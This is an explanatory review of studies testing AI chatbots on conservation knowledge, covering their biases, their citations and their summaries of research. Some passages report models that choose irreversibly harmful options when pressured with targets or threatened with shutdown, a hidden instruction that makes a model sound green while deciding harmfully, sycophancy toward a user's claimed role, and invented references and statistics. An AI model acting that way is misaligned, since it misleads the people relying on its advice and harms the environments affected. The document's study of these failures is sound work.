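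The main problem with this argument is that the models had no data to reason from. An assessor applies the thresholds to population counts and maps, but the models received only a name and had to reply with only a code. A model could be able to apply the criteria perfectly and still fail because it lacks data on how fast a particular fish is declining. The task mostly measures recall of the IUCN's published category. To test reasoning, a researcher would have to supply the data and the criteria, let the model work through them, and include the reasoning models that Uryu left out.

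Taxonomy questions are also easier for reasons unrelated to the reasoning they require, one of which is the multiple-choice format. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), all 20 models tested on images of organisms were far better at choosing a common name from a list than at supplying it unaided.

The other reason is that a species' scientific name reveals much of its classification. Any bat whose name begins with *Pipistrellus* belongs to the family Vespertilionidae, so a model can classify a pipistrelle that its training text never described. But the name doesn't reveal which countries the bat lives in or how many are left, so the model can't infer those facts from a naming pattern and has to have learned them for each species.

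*CLADE* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Three open models declined most questions about species when they had to answer from memory. When they were shown a page that named the species, 84–95% of their answers were right. When the page mentioned only the family, they still answered, but only 22–28% of those answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five options. So these models could use a fact they were shown, but information about the family alone wasn't enough to answer questions about the species.

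Out-of-date facts may explain some of the near misses. The IUCN reassesses species, but old categories can remain in articles, reports and web pages for years. The models Uryu tested were probably trained on text containing many categories from before the 2022–2023 assessments. A model that repeated an old category would often be off by one category, which is the error Uryu attributes to weak reasoning. Comparing the wrong answers with each species' earlier categories would help to separate the two explanations, but Uryu did not do this.

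Finally, the five models are of broadly the same type, so comparing them can't establish whether that type causes the errors. GPT-4.1 scored 42.8% on status and the other four averaged 23.3%, so training and size evidently matter a good deal. Uryu also accepts that the weak results for fungi suggest a shortage of training text.

When a chatbot gives a planner the wrong status for a bat, the remedy depends on the cause of the error. If the model failed to recall the assessment, giving it the assessment should help, but if it can't apply the criteria, the planner needs a human assessor. Uryu recommends leaving the final judgement to experts, which is sensible given these scores, although the experiment doesn't show that models can't make that judgement.

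### Range maps and coastlines

*Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in an earlier test of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had five tasks: predict whether a species was present somewhere, draw its range, list critically endangered species, identify threats and estimate traits. According to their published code, Dorm and colleagues took the threats from the IUCN and the traits from existing databases of birds and mammals.

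The two models did best at predicting species presence, where they were about 20 percentage points more accurate than simple baselines. For threats, they beat random guessing by only about 10 points. Their range maps were poor, reaching "only a third of the mean F1 score", a measure that combines precision and recall. A planner might therefore get a fair answer when asking whether a bat lives in Wales but a bad one when asking where it lives, because the model has to get a whole boundary right instead of choosing between two answers.

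Models do much better on general environmental knowledge. Smail, Santandreu Calonge and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Bridge the Gap in Environmental Knowledge?*, gave six older models a 30-question multiple-choice test for students on subjects such as ecology, climate and pollution. Scores ranged from 22 for Llama 2 to 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test is publicly available, so the questions may have been in some models' training data. Good answers on textbook ecology could make a user far too confident in a chatbot's answers about little-known species.

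Managers also ask questions that have no single correct answer. In *AI-driven insights on coastal management*, Dillon, Provost and Tritinger (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot eight questions, including what part mangroves and wetlands play in protecting coasts and which management strategies had worked best. Three coastal engineers, each with over a decade of experience, scored the replies for accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and depth. A score of 1 meant unsatisfactory, 3 partly correct or incomplete, and 5 fully correct and insightful.

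| Chatbot | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Gemini | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Copilot had the highest average score, but Rater 1 scored it lowest. Each rater also received somewhat different answers to the same questions, so some of the disagreement may come from variation in the chatbots' answers rather than from the raters. Copilot had access to the web, so this isn't purely a test of memory. Dillon and colleagues accept that their results are qualitative.

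The engineers gave the answers their highest marks for clarity and relevance and their lowest for completeness and depth. Gaps and shallow treatment are hard for a non-expert to spot, because a clear and relevant answer gives no sign of what it has left out.

Dillon and colleagues also asked all eight questions in one conversation, and the chatbots kept returning to ideas from their earlier replies. After describing natural defences such as wetlands favourably, they tended to recommend them again without weighing the drawbacks. A planner who has been asking about gantries might do well to start a new conversation before asking about alternatives.

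### The tests are behind the models

All these tests used models that are now old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the newest models in Uryu's test came out in the first half of 2025. *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (2025), the Cambridge test on the Conservation Evidence database, also compares models with and without access to documents, but it is older than Uryu's test. There seems to be no published test of how well the leading models of late 2026 answer questions about species facts or conservation actions from memory.

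Recent papers don't fill the gap. *CLADE* appeared in November 2026, but one of its three models is Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In the same month, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* proposed testing "frontier" models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as a next step. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* (2026) examines OpenAI's Codex, but as a tool for organising biodiversity data, not for recalling facts.

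*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) covers 21 current models, but it tests their choices rather than their knowledge. Each scenario offers at least one option that benefits both people and nature, and one that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The researchers then increase the pressure, for instance by telling the model that only a single business target matters or by threatening to shut it down. The best models now choose the harmful option so rarely that the test can barely distinguish between them. That is reassuring about their priorities, but a model with excellent priorities could still make factual errors, such as placing a bat in the wrong country.

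Current models probably recall more facts than the ones Uryu tested. Claude Fable 5.2 answers most of AA-Omniscience's hard questions correctly, and at least some of that ability very likely extends to wildlife. But a general score can't replace the missing accuracy figures for bats, let alone fungi. Uryu's 27.2% is best treated as a measurement of five models in August 2025, not as the error rate of today's chatbots.

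### What people ask and what tests measure

Even an up-to-date fact test would leave out much of what people want from a chatbot. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) measured this mismatch for climate questions in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. They collected about 6,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, half of them from members of the French public using a specialist climate tool. They compared these with about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a test that language models had generated from textbooks. Another language model sorted all the questions by topic, purpose and the form of answer required.

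Up to 60% of the test questions involved looking up facts, about 40 percentage points more than among real users' questions. Real users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked much more about policy and the move to cleaner energy, which were almost absent from the test. They usually needed a paragraph or a list, whereas the test consisted more of short-answer and multiple-choice questions. The differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues compared only questions about atmospheric science, so the test's narrower range of topics doesn't fully explain them.

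The study is limited because it uses only one test, the people in two of the three collections had agreed to share their conversations, and most wrote in English. It also concerns climate, and there seems to be no similar comparison for conservation. But Uryu's tasks look much like the climate test, with one right answer per question and a fixed format, and the planner's question about gantries closely resembles a request for advice.

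A score for remembered facts can be misleading in either direction. A planner seldom needs a chatbot to recall a Red List category, since anyone can look it up for free, so poor recall there may do little harm. But a recommendation often depends on facts that nobody asked for directly. Advice to build an underpass "for the horseshoe bats in your area" assumes that horseshoe bats live there, and the planner may not think to check. A fact test that covered the species would catch a mistake about where it lives, but wouldn't show whether the chatbot had weighed the evidence for underpasses sensibly.

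Fact tests are popular partly because they are easy to mark. Uryu could score more than half a million answers automatically because the Red List supplied the correct answers. Liu and colleagues point out that real questions are open-ended and depend on context, so reference answers are hard to collect in bulk. Dillon and colleagues used experts instead and could mark only eight questions, on which the experts often disagreed.

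## Whose evidence and whose priorities do the answers reflect?

A chatbot that recommends building an underpass in Kenya based only on studies of European bats shows an inherited bias. This bias builds up in stages, through which species and places researchers study, what they publish and in which language, what developers collect for training, which answers raters prefer, and which answer the model gives most often.

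### From field studies to a chatbot's answer

Researchers study some regions and species more than others. Staples found that the strongest study designs cluster in a few rich regions. Uryu points to research showing that culture and media attention steer scientific effort and conservation money, often towards charismatic mammals. This uneven attention is probably where the better scores for vertebrates in Uryu's own test originate.

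A model trained mainly on English text also misses much of the evidence that governments rely on. About 65% of the references in national biodiversity assessments are in other languages, according to a figure Uryu cites. An AI system can't take into account knowledge that nobody has digitised, either. South African conservation scientists writing in the magazine Stuff give the example of an ecologist who learns from local people that they plan to expand their farms.

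Developers then train on what they can collect. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes this material as heavily skewed towards the Global North, meaning the richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America. Two findings from outside conservation suggest what follows:

- Models can accurately rank holidays in the United States by popularity, but do much worse on those of Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, according to the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).
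- *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reconstructing journeys. They did worse in the Global South, and for three of them the gap between Africa and North America was as large as 50%. GPT-4.1 was unexpectedly good in South Asia, where most of the journeys were hikes in Bhutan.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people whose ratings are used to tune chatbots tend to favour answers the untuned model was already likely to give, even when other answers are equally correct, and collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. *Long-Tail Knowledge* also reports that tuned models lean towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people in Western countries. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that tuning reduces the variety of a model's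 answers, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this as a problem.

### How 70/30 becomes nearly 100/0

Suppose 70% of the texts about restoring degraded land recommend planting trees, and 30% recommend managing fire and grazing instead. A model that matched its training text would recommend trees in about 70 of every 100 conversations.

Tuning changes the proportions. *The Steering Budget* (2026) explains that training on a reward multiplies each answer's share by a factor that depends on the answer's score. If raters like the familiar advice enough to make its factor three times as large as the other answer's, the 70:30 split becomes 210:30, and trees account for 87.5% of the total.

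| What happens to the answers | Plant trees | Manage fire and grazing |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches its sources | 70% | 30% |
| Tuning favours trees by a factor of 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Tuning favours trees by a factor of 9 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Model always gives the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |

The last row needs no tuning. A majority of any size is enough if the model always gives its likeliest answer.

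A real chatbot, however, can mention both options in a single reply. The narrowing isn't certain either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some data, give answers that are more varied than the texts they are meant to match.

Following the majority usually helps when a question has one right answer everywhere. It does harm when the minority advice is right for a particular kind of place, for instance if the 30% all came from grasslands. This harm is hard to notice because, as *The Steering Budget* points out, a reward scores one answer at a time, while variety is a property of the whole collection. Users are in much the same position as the raters, since a hundred managers could each receive the same sensible-looking reply without knowing that the others had received it too.

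### ChatGPT on ecological restoration

Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, measured this kind of skew in two studies published in 2024. They collected the answers in 2023, so the results describe older models.

CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* summarises a study in which researchers wrote 30 questions about restoring ecosystems: ten on knowledge and experts, ten on the organisations involved and ten on techniques. They put each question to ChatGPT's 3.5 model 1,000 times, for 30,000 answers in total.

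The answers mentioned 145 countries, but two-thirds of the sources came from the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia. Information about high-income countries appeared 7.8 times as often as information about low- and lower-middle-income ones. South Asia accounted for 1.8% and Sub-Saharan Africa for 6.1%. Indigenous and community organisations accounted for 2% of mentions of organisations.

Urzedo and colleagues also compared the answers with official promises to restore land. ChatGPT never mentioned almost a quarter of the 81 countries that had made such promises, but it described 40 high-income countries that had made none. The omitted countries included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Central African Republic, which together aim to restore more than 16 million hectares by 2030.

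The team checked 150 of the experts ChatGPT had named and found that 57 had a wrong name, a wrong affiliation or no connection with restoration. Of the named experts, 66% worked in the United States, and 68% of the content came mainly from male researchers. CSIRO's summary combines these two figures and attributes more than two-thirds of the answers to male academics at American universities, which the study doesn't show.

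The other study compared GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4. The team asked each model 20 questions, 1,000 times each, producing 40,000 answers in total, and looked up the first 100 different experts each model named. GPT-4 was better in some ways. The accuracy of its expert list rose by 32.8%, and its answers included 33 countries that GPT-3.5 had left out. The share of experts based in the United States fell from 73% to 57%.

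But mentions remained concentrated in a small share of countries. The most mentioned 8% of countries received 72.2% of all mentions from GPT-3.5 and 75.5% from GPT-4. According to the study's abstract, Indigenous organisations made up 10% of GPT-4's evidence and low-income countries 2%. A developer can evidently reduce the number of invented experts without much changing which countries the real ones come from.

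The abstract also gives 88% as the share of GPT-4's evidence that came from high-income countries, but in the text that figure covers high- and upper-middle-income countries combined, a group that includes Brazil and South Africa. The text is more likely to be correct, so the abstract probably overstates the share from high-income countries.

Nobody appears to have repeated either study on the leading models of late 2026. The closest newer work, *Examining preference in chatbot answers related to ecological restoration prescriptions* (Pape and Woodrich, 2026), looks at chatbots' plans for restoring North American ecosystems. As described in the treehugger podcast's *Default Prescriptions with Timothy Pape & Sam Woodrich* (2026), the plans sound much alike. They recommend planting native species and removing invasive ones, with little about local people or economics. This suggests that even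 on a well-studied continent, chatbots tend to give the same standard prescription for places that need different ones.

A small test outside conservation suggests that more recent products are skewed too. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, including questions about "development", and found that the answers relied on Western ideas of it. They call the study exploratory, and we can't use it to estimate how often answers about restoration would be wrong.

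### Planting trees on a savanna

Suppose a manager in Kenya asks a chatbot how to restore 500 hectares of degraded land, but doesn't mention that the land is savanna, a grassland with scattered trees. The chatbot recommends planting native trees and says they store carbon, protect the soil and provide habitat.

All of this may be true of a cleared forest, but on a savanna, dense planting shades out the grasses and removes the open ground that many of its animals need. Urzedo told CSIRO that planting trees in ecosystems that aren't forests can also degrade soil and make water scarcer. Checking the references wouldn't expose the mistake of applying forest studies to a grassland.

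The answers Urzedo and colleagues collected were skewed the same way. Trees made up almost 92% of mentions of plant types, and savannas 0.3% of mentions of ecosystems. Planting was the most common technique, at 46%, and the answers barely mentioned alternatives such as sowing seed directly. Only 2.3% of the content on techniques covered negative effects, and positive statements were 25 times as common.

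The South African scientists in Stuff warn that a chatbot might give bad advice, such as planting trees on savanna, but they don't report a case where one did. A low share of mentions in answers to general questions doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered a question that included the word "savanna", which might well have changed the advice. Asking current models the manager's question with and without that word would easily settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

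### Is the chatbot any worse than the journals?

A manager who ignored chatbots and read the journals would encounter much of the same bias. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes geographical bias as a known problem in ecological research that persists when people apply AI to questions about the benefits nature provides. A fair comparison therefore sets the chatbot against the search the manager would otherwise have done.

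Neither of Urzedo's studies compares ChatGPT's answers with where the published research comes from. If two-thirds of the published research on restoration comes from the same rich countries, ChatGPT's answers matched it. The figures on national promises show that the answers are a poor match for where governments plan to restore land, but the published research may be just as poor a match. The researchers say that someone needs to count the real experts in each region and compare the totals with ChatGPT's lists.

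Better evidence comes from news. *Web search in Latin America* compared language models that could search the web with ordinary search engines, and found that the models used news that was less local and less diverse. The same paper describes earlier work on travel advice, in which models over-recommended places that were already popular and offered fewer and less detailed suggestions for poorer countries. These results aren't about conservation, but they resemble the 70/30 example because the chatbots made an existing skew worse.

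A chatbot can also present loose associations as judgements. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 20 million ChatGPT queries, such as "Which country is safer?" and "Where are people more beautiful?" The answers systematically favoured wealthier Western regions. Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that the study used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Its questions were also subjective, so the results are better evidence of the associations a model has learned than of how it would handle evidence on bats.

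The manager may also lose context, such as whether the studies disagree. Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano (2026), in *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability*, argue, without measuring the effect, that AI systems favour standardised, data-rich knowledge and then reduce uncertainty to confident-sounding recommendations.

In some cases a chatbot may reduce the skew. A planner who reads only English could ask one to find and summarise studies in Portuguese or Japanese. *Can AI support locally-led nature restoration?*, from the research organisation IIED, describes a tool that lets farmers send questions in their own language by text, voice or image and receive AI-generated advice. IIED also warns that bad advice could threaten food supplies and that the tool could widen the gap between farmers who are comfortable with technology and those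 who aren't. For someone with no adviser within reach, a skewed answer might still be better than none, provided it doesn't lead them to do something harmful, such as planting a forest on their pasture.

### Agreeing with the user

The ratings people give a model's answers during tuning affect how it treats the user as well as what it recommends. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view or give way under pressure. Citing earlier research, *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) attributes it partly to raters' tendency to prefer answers that agree with them.

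A planner could unintentionally lead a chatbot to tell them what they want to hear. "Do bat gantries work?" and "We've chosen a gantry, so please set out why it's the right option" concern the same evidence, but the second reveals which answer the planner wants. Even if the user states no opinion, a job title or a saved note about an employer may be enough of a hint.

Kunkel and colleagues tested this as part of a larger study of environmental attitudes. They gave 31 models 17 questions from a long-running German survey, whose 2024 round had 2,552 respondents. Seven questions were about feelings, such as worry about the conditions we leave to future generations, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether economic growth has natural limits. The researchers converted the replies into two scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most environmentally minded.

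On both scores, 19 of the 31 models were greener than the average German, and four were less green. The differences were moderate, with 22 models falling within the range that covers about two-thirds of the German public. A model's size and country of origin made no systematic difference.

The models' answers about money were less green. Most priced the emission of a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency puts the damage at 300 euros. Some answers also depended heavily on wording. The amount a model said it would invest to preserve ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions, so a chatbot's valuation of an ecosystem is best treated as a guess.

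The researchers then tested three models with professional roles, including chief financial officer and environmental campaigner. The prompt either assigned the role to the model ("You are a CFO") or had the user claim it ("I am a CFO"). The table shows how far the model's two scores moved on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new positions on a graph. For example, a fall of 1.4 points on both scores is a move of about 2.

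| Model | Model given the role | User claims the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score changed most in response to the user's identity, and GPT-5.2's changed least. These shifts are large, because all 31 models scored between 6 and 10 when no role was given. A chatbot's apparent attitude may therefore depend about as much on who is asking as on which chatbot they use.

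Some of this movement may be role-play rather than flattery, since "I am a CFO" before a survey question could reasonably be read as a request to answer as a CFO would. The models also had to reply in a fixed format with no room for explanation. The questions measured attitudes, so the study doesn't show whether a model would change its account of a bat count to suit the user.

Asking a chatbot what local people think, such as how fishers will view a closed fishing ground, is a poor substitute for asking them. The German survey divides the public into five groups, from committed environmentalists to people who reject environmental policy. Even when the user claimed to belong to one of these groups, the three models' scores missed that group's real position by an average of about 2 points.

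A chatbot whose answers favour protecting nature may still give poor conservation advice. It might too readily recommend anything that sounds helpful to wildlife, such as a bat gantry. Kunkel and colleagues also cite research showing that chatbots tend to recommend gradual, technical solutions and avoid blaming powerful companies. If that carries over to advice on roads, a chatbot would be more likely to suggest adding a crossing structure than to question the route.

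### Do the green choices hold under pressure?

People under pressure to finish a project may pass that pressure on to the chatbot. Northen and Wang tested what happens then, using 40 scenarios at six levels of pressure. Their main measure uses the 22 scenarios in which one option does irreversible harm. For Qwen3-30B, a model that anyone can download, the share of harmful choices rose as follows:

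| Pressure on the model | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Mention of a performance target | 0% |
| The target is the only measure | 9% |
| Threat to shut the model down | 14% |
| Order to ignore side effects | 64% |
| Maximum | 77% |

Northen and Wang combine the six levels into a score between 0 and 1, counting the lowest and highest levels at half weight. Qwen3-30B scored 0.250. Under a slightly different procedure, the 21 commercially available models scored from 0.000 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 never chose the harmful option in a scored answer, and the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232.

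The rest did worse, some much worse. Given how the score weights each level, a model can reach 0.927 only if it makes the harmful choice in well over half the scenarios when someone has merely mentioned a performance target, without any threat. Planners mention such targets all the time.

Northen and Wang describe most leading models as "shallow", meaning that they express concern for nature and then abandon it under pressure. The evidence that the models express concern is weaker than this description suggests. Ten of the 21 models gave no usable rating of their own concern, and the check comparing models' words with their choices found a gap in only six.

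Hidden instructions had a stronger effect than pressure. Companies that build products on a model can add standing instructions that the user never sees. When Northen and Wang told Qwen3-30B to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on short-term business figures, its score rose from 0.250 to 0.973, and it chose the harmful option in 91% of the scenarios with no pressure. A planner using a contractor's chatbot would read the warm language but could not see the instruction.

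The exact scores are fragile. The researchers ran each model only once, and updating just the software that runs Qwen3-30B lowered its score from 0.250 to 0.196. AI wrote the scenarios under human direction, and the team used Claude models for much of the coding, analysis and drafting. Northen and Wang acknowledge that this could favour Claude models, which took the top places.

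## Can the references and summaries be trusted?

A planner can't see the training text or the ratings that skewed a chatbot's answer, but can check its references. Suppose the chatbot writes that 85% of bats crossed safely at one English gantry, and cites the 2012 study. The study exists, and its counts for the A69 match that figure. But only a handful of those bats flew within 2 metres of the wires, so the study provides little evidence that the gantry helped them.

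A reference helps the planner only if the source exists, it supports the claim attached to it, and the answer conveys how strong the evidence is. The planner can check that a paper exists in a minute with a search engine. To check that it supports the claim, the planner has to read it, and judging the strength of the evidence also requires knowing something about the other studies.

### Does the source exist?

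Early chatbots often invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's cited works that did not exist. Many combined a real researcher's name with a made-up title, so a reader who recognised the name might have looked no further. The same paper describes a study of 3,451 references from four models. More than 80% were false when the prompt concerned lower-income countries, so the planner in Kenya may be especially likely to get false references.

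Those models answered from memory, but most chatbots can now search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in spring 2026 with search switched on. They picked 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, gave each model the title and first author of each paper, and asked for the full reference. They then checked the references against publishers' records on up to nine details, including the year, journal, page numbers and DOI (the permanent code that identifies a paper online).

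The models got 83.6% of the reference details right and invented only 1.8%, but just 50.9% of the references had every detail right. The other half were flawed rather than fake, and the most common fault was a missing detail, such as the issue number. Only 14 of the 2,793 references contained three or more details from a different paper.

| Papers | Details correct | References fully correct (range across models) |
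|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

This test measures how well a model completes the reference for a paper the user already knows about. We can learn little from it about whether the model would invent a paper when someone asks for evidence, as the planner does.

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, did ask openly. They requested references on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine from three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini, on three consecutive days, and checked all 1,947 references. ChatGPT-4.1 with web search did best, with 51% of its references accurate. Between 0% and 26% of references were entirely false, depending on the version and the day. The answers also changed from day to day, so a planner who asks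 again tomorrow may get a different reading list. Each topic came from one well-known guideline paper, and no version cited that paper correctly on all three days for more than 20% of the topics.

Search reduces the number of invented references because it gives the model real titles. But the model still writes each reference one fragment at a time, and it can't infer arbitrary details such as a DOI or page range from the title. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that wrong author names often belonged to other papers on the same web page. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit, which is enough to lead to a different paper.

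Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the right paper but write its details from memory instead of copying them. They can't confirm this because the search products don't reveal where each detail came from. The fall in accuracy for new papers fits their explanation, since the models searched for over 97% of those papers and still got a third of the details wrong. But part of the fall is probably because search engines did not yet cover the newest papers well. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers dropped from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, even though its reported knowledge ended before either year.

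Chatbots often cite web pages instead of journal papers, and the addresses they give can be false too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses cited by ten search-enabled systems. Between 3% and 13%, depending on the system, were dead and had never appeared in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web. Rao and colleagues count these as invented, but some may have been real pages that the archive never saved, so the true rate could be a little lower.

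Two of the ten were "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary chatbots. Nearly all of the difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is below the chatbots' average. Google's agent also gave the most addresses, about 113 per question, so a long reference list doesn't show that the references are reliable. Link-checking software can remove most of the dead addresses.

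A chatbot may not need search to name real sources on a famous topic. In *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, Qi and Pan (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name key trials of a class of lung cancer drugs from memory. Qi and Pan could trace all 46 sources they checked. Thousands of articles discuss those trials, whereas the Conservation Evidence page on bat gantries is based on three studies.

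### Does the source support the claim?

A working link shows that the cited page exists, but the page may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that gave a roughly correct figure for how well an mRNA vaccine works, but cited a real, indexed paper about eyes that never mentioned a vaccine.

Jeong collected 4,863 citations from three models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1. The models had been researching unsolved biomedical questions with tools that search medical databases. Only about 35 of the citations (0.7%) did not lead to a real source. An AI judge then compared the titles and abstracts of 4,649 real sources with the claims they were meant to support. In 15.9% of cases, it judged that the source did not support the claim. With a second AI judge, from a different developer, the figure was 10.6%.

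The first judge also found that 46.7% of the real sources supported their claim only in part. (Jeong's text gives 28.1% in one place, but the results for the three models add up to 46.7%.) Applied to a report with 40 references, these rates give:

| Type of reference | Expected number out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Source does not exist | 0.3 |
| Source exists but does not support the claim | 6.3 |
| Source supports part of the claim | 18.5 |
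| Source fully supports the claim | 14.9 |

About one such report in four would contain an invented reference, and almost every report would contain some references that don't support their claims. The planner could click all 40 links, find that every one works, and still have six references that don't support their claims. At the second judge's rate there would be about four, and only about 1% of reports would have none. These last estimates assume that citation errors are independent, but errors are likely to cluster. Models also differ. The first judge's rate was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6.

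No medical expert has checked the judges' verdicts. In a small trial, people without specialist training flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did, and often disagreed with them. Reading full papers instead of abstracts made almost no difference to the rate, which was 16.1% in a sample of 149. The questions were unusually hard because nobody has settled them. Models may do better on a question with a clear answer in the literature, but whether gantries work isn't settled either.

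The low rate of invention may also depend on the search tools. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge 17 medical claims and cite papers to support their verdicts. Each model cited roughly 42 to 48 papers, of which between 11% and 58% were valid. Yet the models got between 9 and 14 of the 17 verdicts right, so a correct conclusion can come with mostly invalid references. Most of the models accepted every true claim, so their mistakes were on the false ones. A planner who asks whether an action works should therefore be wary of a model that tends to answer yes.

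### Where a research agent loses the thread

Deep research systems divide the work among several "agents", each a language model with its own task. Searchers read web pages and select or summarise what matters. Researchers combine that material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems on 20 questions to find where claims lose their support. They sampled up to 200 sentences or extracts from each type of agent and checked them against the material that the agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if its content had no basis in that material, or if its citation was missing or incomplete.

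| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher copies passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher summarises one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher summarises several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher writes notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator assembles the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

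The agents did well when they handled one document at a time but much worse when they had to combine several. Model quality matters too. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and even its summaries of single documents had far more mistakes than MS-Agent's.

Hirsch and colleagues then traced each faulty sentence in the finished reports back to its origin. They traced 84.7% of them to the orchestrator in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the orchestrator's share was high even though the researchers made mistakes more than twice as often, because many of the researchers' notes never reach the report, while every sentence in it passes through the orchestrator. The tracing also works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so a late mistake can hide an earlier one.

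Most of the faults in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were in the citations, and the statements themselves may well have been true. About 31% of AI-Q's faults were hallucinations. For TrajectoryKit the figure was 95%, typically precise statistics that the orchestrator had made up and attached to real sources.

On the gantry question, a summary could drift from its sources as agents pass it along. One searcher correctly notes that 97 of 180 bats crossed at the French gantry, and that the researchers did not report how high they flew. Another notes that some bats in northern England flew close to the wires. A researcher agent combines these as "Studies in France and England recorded bats using gantries." The orchestrator changes this to "Gantries help bats cross roads safely" and attaches both references. Both papers are real and about gantries, but neither shows that gantries help bats cross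 safely.

The results suggest keeping the original wording for as long as possible. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The planner could ask the chatbot to quote the passage in each paper that supports the chatbot's claim, then check that the paper contains it.

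### Does the summary claim more than the study did?

Even a summary of the right paper can overstate what the paper found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

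- dropping the limits on who or what the result applies to ("patients in the trial" becomes "patients")
- moving from the past tense to the present ("reduced" becomes "reduces")
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

One trial found that a weekly diabetes drug, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

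The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts and how many of the models' summaries of them contained at least one broad conclusion. The last column covers summaries the models wrote when instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
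| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

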